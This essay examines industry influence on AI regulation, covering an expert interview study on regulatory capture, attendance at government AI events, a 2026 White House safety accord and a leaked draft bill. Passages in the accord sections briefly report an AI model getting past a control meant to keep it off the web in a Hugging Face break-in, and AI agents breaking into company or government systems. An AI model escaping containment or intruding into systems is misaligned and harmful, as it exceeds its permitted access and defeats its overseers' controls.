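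Influence must also do harm to count as capture. If California's law on independent auditing turns out to be good, OpenAI's late support doesn't count against the law.

The first condition is harder to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' experts suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, fairness and legal certainty. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from some requirements. He was clearly trying to influence the law. But because Mistral releases open models, signatories of Mozilla's statement on openness would probably judge such an exemption very differently from someone who worries mainly about misuse.

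### What outside experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of company influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners with officials, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered academic capture, meaning influence on policy through universities, and nine covered companies withholding or selecting information.

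An AI ethics researcher said that companies keep attention on generated text and images, so that policymakers overlook military, police and surveillance uses. A British policy expert described workshops where companies tell officials which harms matter. Other experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies become the starting point for regulation.

Companies also like to argue about technical details, according to the former congressional staffer, who compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Such arguments also shut out groups that have a stake in a policy but no engineers.

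These counts show what experts outside the companies believed, and the interview method probably made the counts higher. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, and people recognise more items on a list than they would name unprompted. The study also looked only for harmful influence. Lobbying figures are firmer evidence of how much industry tries to influence rules, though not of whether it succeeds. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them.

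Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. The usual story is the opposite, that big companies ask for strict rules to keep out small ones. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy against competitors. One said companies weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies, as Anthropic's share sale showed. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point.

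Most interviewees also thought that capture had not yet happened. Since then, American policy has moved closer to letting companies regulate themselves, one of the outcomes they feared. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as formalising industry self-regulation after the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

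Secrecy has made outside influence harder as well. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The government kept it confidential, so a union or a university can hardly point out subjects it leaves out. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked President Trump in September to publish the framework.

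### Who was in the room

Guest lists give some idea of whom governments chose to hear.

| Event | Industry | People from outside industry and government | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House pledges, July 2023 | Seven companies | None in the White House's description of the meeting | Voluntary pledges |
| US Senate forums, September to December 2023 | Executives, investors and trade associations | Academics, unions and civil society | Advice to senators |
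| India summit, February 2026 | "Many hundreds" of people, by one estimate | About 150 academics, by the same estimate, among others | A declaration without concrete commitments |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 19 executives and investors on the guest list | None on the guest list | A voluntary accord |

President Biden's meeting in July 2023 was for companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) describes the pledges as meant to ensure that products are safe before release, with outside oversight in some cases. The pledges didn't specify who would audit the technology, according to an Associated Press passage reprinted by the blog Crooks and Liars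 (2023).

The Senate invited a much wider range of people that autumn. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests over nine sessions. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates attended the first, but the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, did too. The 21 guests at the second included the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to VentureBeat.

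Chuck Schumer, the Democratic senator who organised the forums, called the group "balanced and diverse". Others complained that the sessions were closed to the public. Axios (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who use generative AI had also written to Schumer, asking to be included in a conversation they thought companies dominated. The Writers Guild of America was invited, but writers who fear that AI will replace them may want different laws from artists who work with it. So a government that wants to hear from creative workers still has to decide which of them to invite.

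The forums were the most inclusive of the four events, but outsiders seem to have gained little power from them because the meetings didn't lead to a decision. Austin wrote in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (October 2026) that companies were filling a vacuum left by Congress.

#### The summits after Bletchley

The 2023 Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title, but the next three, in South Korea, France and India, dropped the word. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, compares the summits to trade fairs. He says that industry heavily outnumbered academics in New Delhi, and that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, held a roundtable with chief executives but nothing similar for universities. Nadesalingam is an academic who wants more academics at the summits, and he gives no source for his attendance figures, so they are only a rough guide.

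The Indian summit's agenda covered inclusion, human capital and the social uses of AI, which might have pleased the unions and rights groups that thought Bletchley was too concerned with remote dangers. But the shift away from existential risk did not by itself lead to enforceable rights. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed the final declaration without making any concrete commitments. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines", and Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

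The declaration also stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", as quoted by MeriTalk. Companies would like that wording, but they may not have needed to ask for it, given the American government's own position. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation and spoke about rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

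#### Lunch at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted a lunch for technology leaders, at which six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names 31 confirmed guests: Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson, 19 executives and investors, and ten officials. None represented a university, a union, a rights group or a safety organisation.

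This was a list of people who had accepted, so it may not exactly match who attended. Austin reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was at the signing. Isenstadt and Curi don't mention him, but that omission doesn't change the general picture.

### What the accord asks for

The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, as explained by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

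1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, including the risk that it helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical threats. They should also stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
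4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the accord. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. They promised to form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold its first board committee meeting on the accord by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

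Each company will hire its own auditor, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The 2023 pledges had left open who would choose the auditor. An auditor who is too strict could lose the contract. Companies listed on a stock exchange also hire their own accountants, but those accountants work to published standards and answer to a regulator. Under the accord, the AI companies will also meet regularly to write the safety standards, so a lenient auditor may not have broken any rule. Some of Wei and colleagues' experts had already worried in 2024 that auditors would lack independence, partly because they go to the same events as the people they audit.

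The accord may not require much new work. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already follow several of its practices, and that leading laboratories' existing controls don't always work. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past a control meant to keep it off the web. An independent audit of such controls would be valuable if the auditor were free to publish a bad result, but the commitments released so far don't mention publication.

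#### Is the accord an example of capture?

Gebru thinks so, and the companies did gain the accord's approval of their regular meetings. They had complained that antitrust law prevented them from cooperating on safety. Austin also describes plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a body they would fund, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They say they modelled it on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, but it would have no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees that organisation.

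It is harder to show that the companies' influence produced the accord. Trump didn't need persuading to avoid regulation. He had recently threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", so at least one company seemed to want more than the government offered.

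Wei and colleagues' definition could still cover this case, because it includes cultural capture, in which officials and executives share assumptions or backgrounds. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, was at the lunch and said afterwards that the companies were "accepting responsibility". But if shared beliefs count as influence, almost any policy an industry likes will meet the second condition.

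The first condition still depends on what would have happened without the accord. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", but it could also give Congress a reason to do nothing. Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Such a wide gap between what people want and what the government has asked for is a reason for suspicion, though voters can be wrong about their own interests. The charge of capture is plausible but so far unproven.

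### What outsiders changed that autumn

Outsiders had more success with a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten.

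The critics won a modest concession, a promise about one part of a draft, but they won it early. A policy executive at a European think tank had told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like. Usually only companies are talking to officials at that stage. Outsiders joined in here only because somebody leaked the document, and they can't rely on another leak.

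Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

The groups' results are weak evidence of how many votes they moved. Transformer also found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a Democratic landslide, a group that backed mostly Democrats would have a good record even if it had spent nothing. Still, politicians notice which endorsements go with winning, and a candidate who thinks industry money won't protect them may be more willing to vote for regulation.

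Safety groups are also trying to build public support. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Did rights and labour groups gain as much?

Neither safety groups nor unions had a place at Trump's lunch, but the accord covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and alignment, which are central subjects in AI safety. It has nothing comparable on discrimination or working conditions. The task force's first big project, a report it commissioned from the president's science advisers, similarly covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

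The year's incidents explain why safety researchers' questions reached the White House better than lobbying by safety groups does. The accord's language about intruding into other systems followed disclosures by three of the companies that signed it. When an AI agent breaks into a company or a government portal, the victim is powerful and the event makes the news, whereas a job applicant wrongly rejected by software may never learn of the error. Safety researchers therefore didn't have to be present for their questions to be considered, while unions and rights groups needed a representative there to raise theirs.

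Labour's concerns got more attention in the midterm elections than at the White House. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These are present harms that evidently worry voters. But politicians can campaign on job losses without giving unions any say in the remedy. In 2023 the head of the AFL-CIO could at least tell senators directly what she wanted.

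Rights groups could also benefit from the FTC's new investigation into harms to consumers from AI, although one of the agency's officials also said that America needed to win the race. If Anthropic's rewritten bill leaves more state laws standing, some of those may protect workers or tenants. Safety groups' gains are fragile too, because so far they consist of voluntary commitments, a promise to redraft and a more sympathetic Congress.

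### Why companies should be in the room

Excluding the companies would make the rules worse. Someone who writes a rule about AI agents escaping from a test needs to know how companies isolate the agents and how that isolation fails. The people who know most about this are employed by the companies where the isolation failed. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge and shows them what companies are doing.

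Companies can also have an honest interest in rules that work, since a badly designed rule costs them money without making anybody safer. But officials receive the useful information and the sales pitch together. The former congressional staffer remembered a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. Their evidence mixed real expertise with points that served the company, and a listener without expertise of her own couldn't easily separate the two.

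Some executives claim that only people who build AI understand it. One interviewee said that these executives dismiss other experts as "old" and out of date. The argument is poor because people who build AI, such as Hinton and LeCun, disagree sharply about it, and because building AI doesn't teach them what it is like to lose a job to it.

### Ways to balance the companies' influence

The most direct remedy is for governments to employ their own experts. Wei and colleagues suggest fully funding America's standards agency, NIST, and one of their interviewees wanted public investment in computing for AI. Officials who could test a model themselves would depend less on its maker's account. The former staffer thought that technical staff made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulations. That could be because those offices were better informed or because they had absorbed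 the industry's view. It matters who employs the experts, because some companies have helped to pay for technical staff in Congress.

Independent funding would help universities, think tanks and auditors disagree with companies. For the accord, a regulator could charge each company a fee and choose its auditor, so a company that disliked the findings couldn't hire a friendlier auditor the next year.

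Groups that AI affects need to take part before the agenda is settled. A union that joined the accord talks in December could have argued over deadlines, but by then the companies and the White House had agreed on the four layers, none of which covered hiring software. Wei and colleagues' experts favoured open consultations, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must accept comments from anyone. Most of them doubted that disclosing lobbyists' meetings and gifts would be enough. The leak of Anthropic's bill suggests that publishing drafts may do more, because critics can then object to specific wording.

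Wei and colleagues admit that wider consultation slows policy down, and companies will keep training models in the meantime. The task force has only 120 days for its work. To partly address this problem, a government could immediately require companies to report serious incidents, which few people outside the companies would oppose, and take longer over rules that safety researchers, unions and rights groups disagree about.
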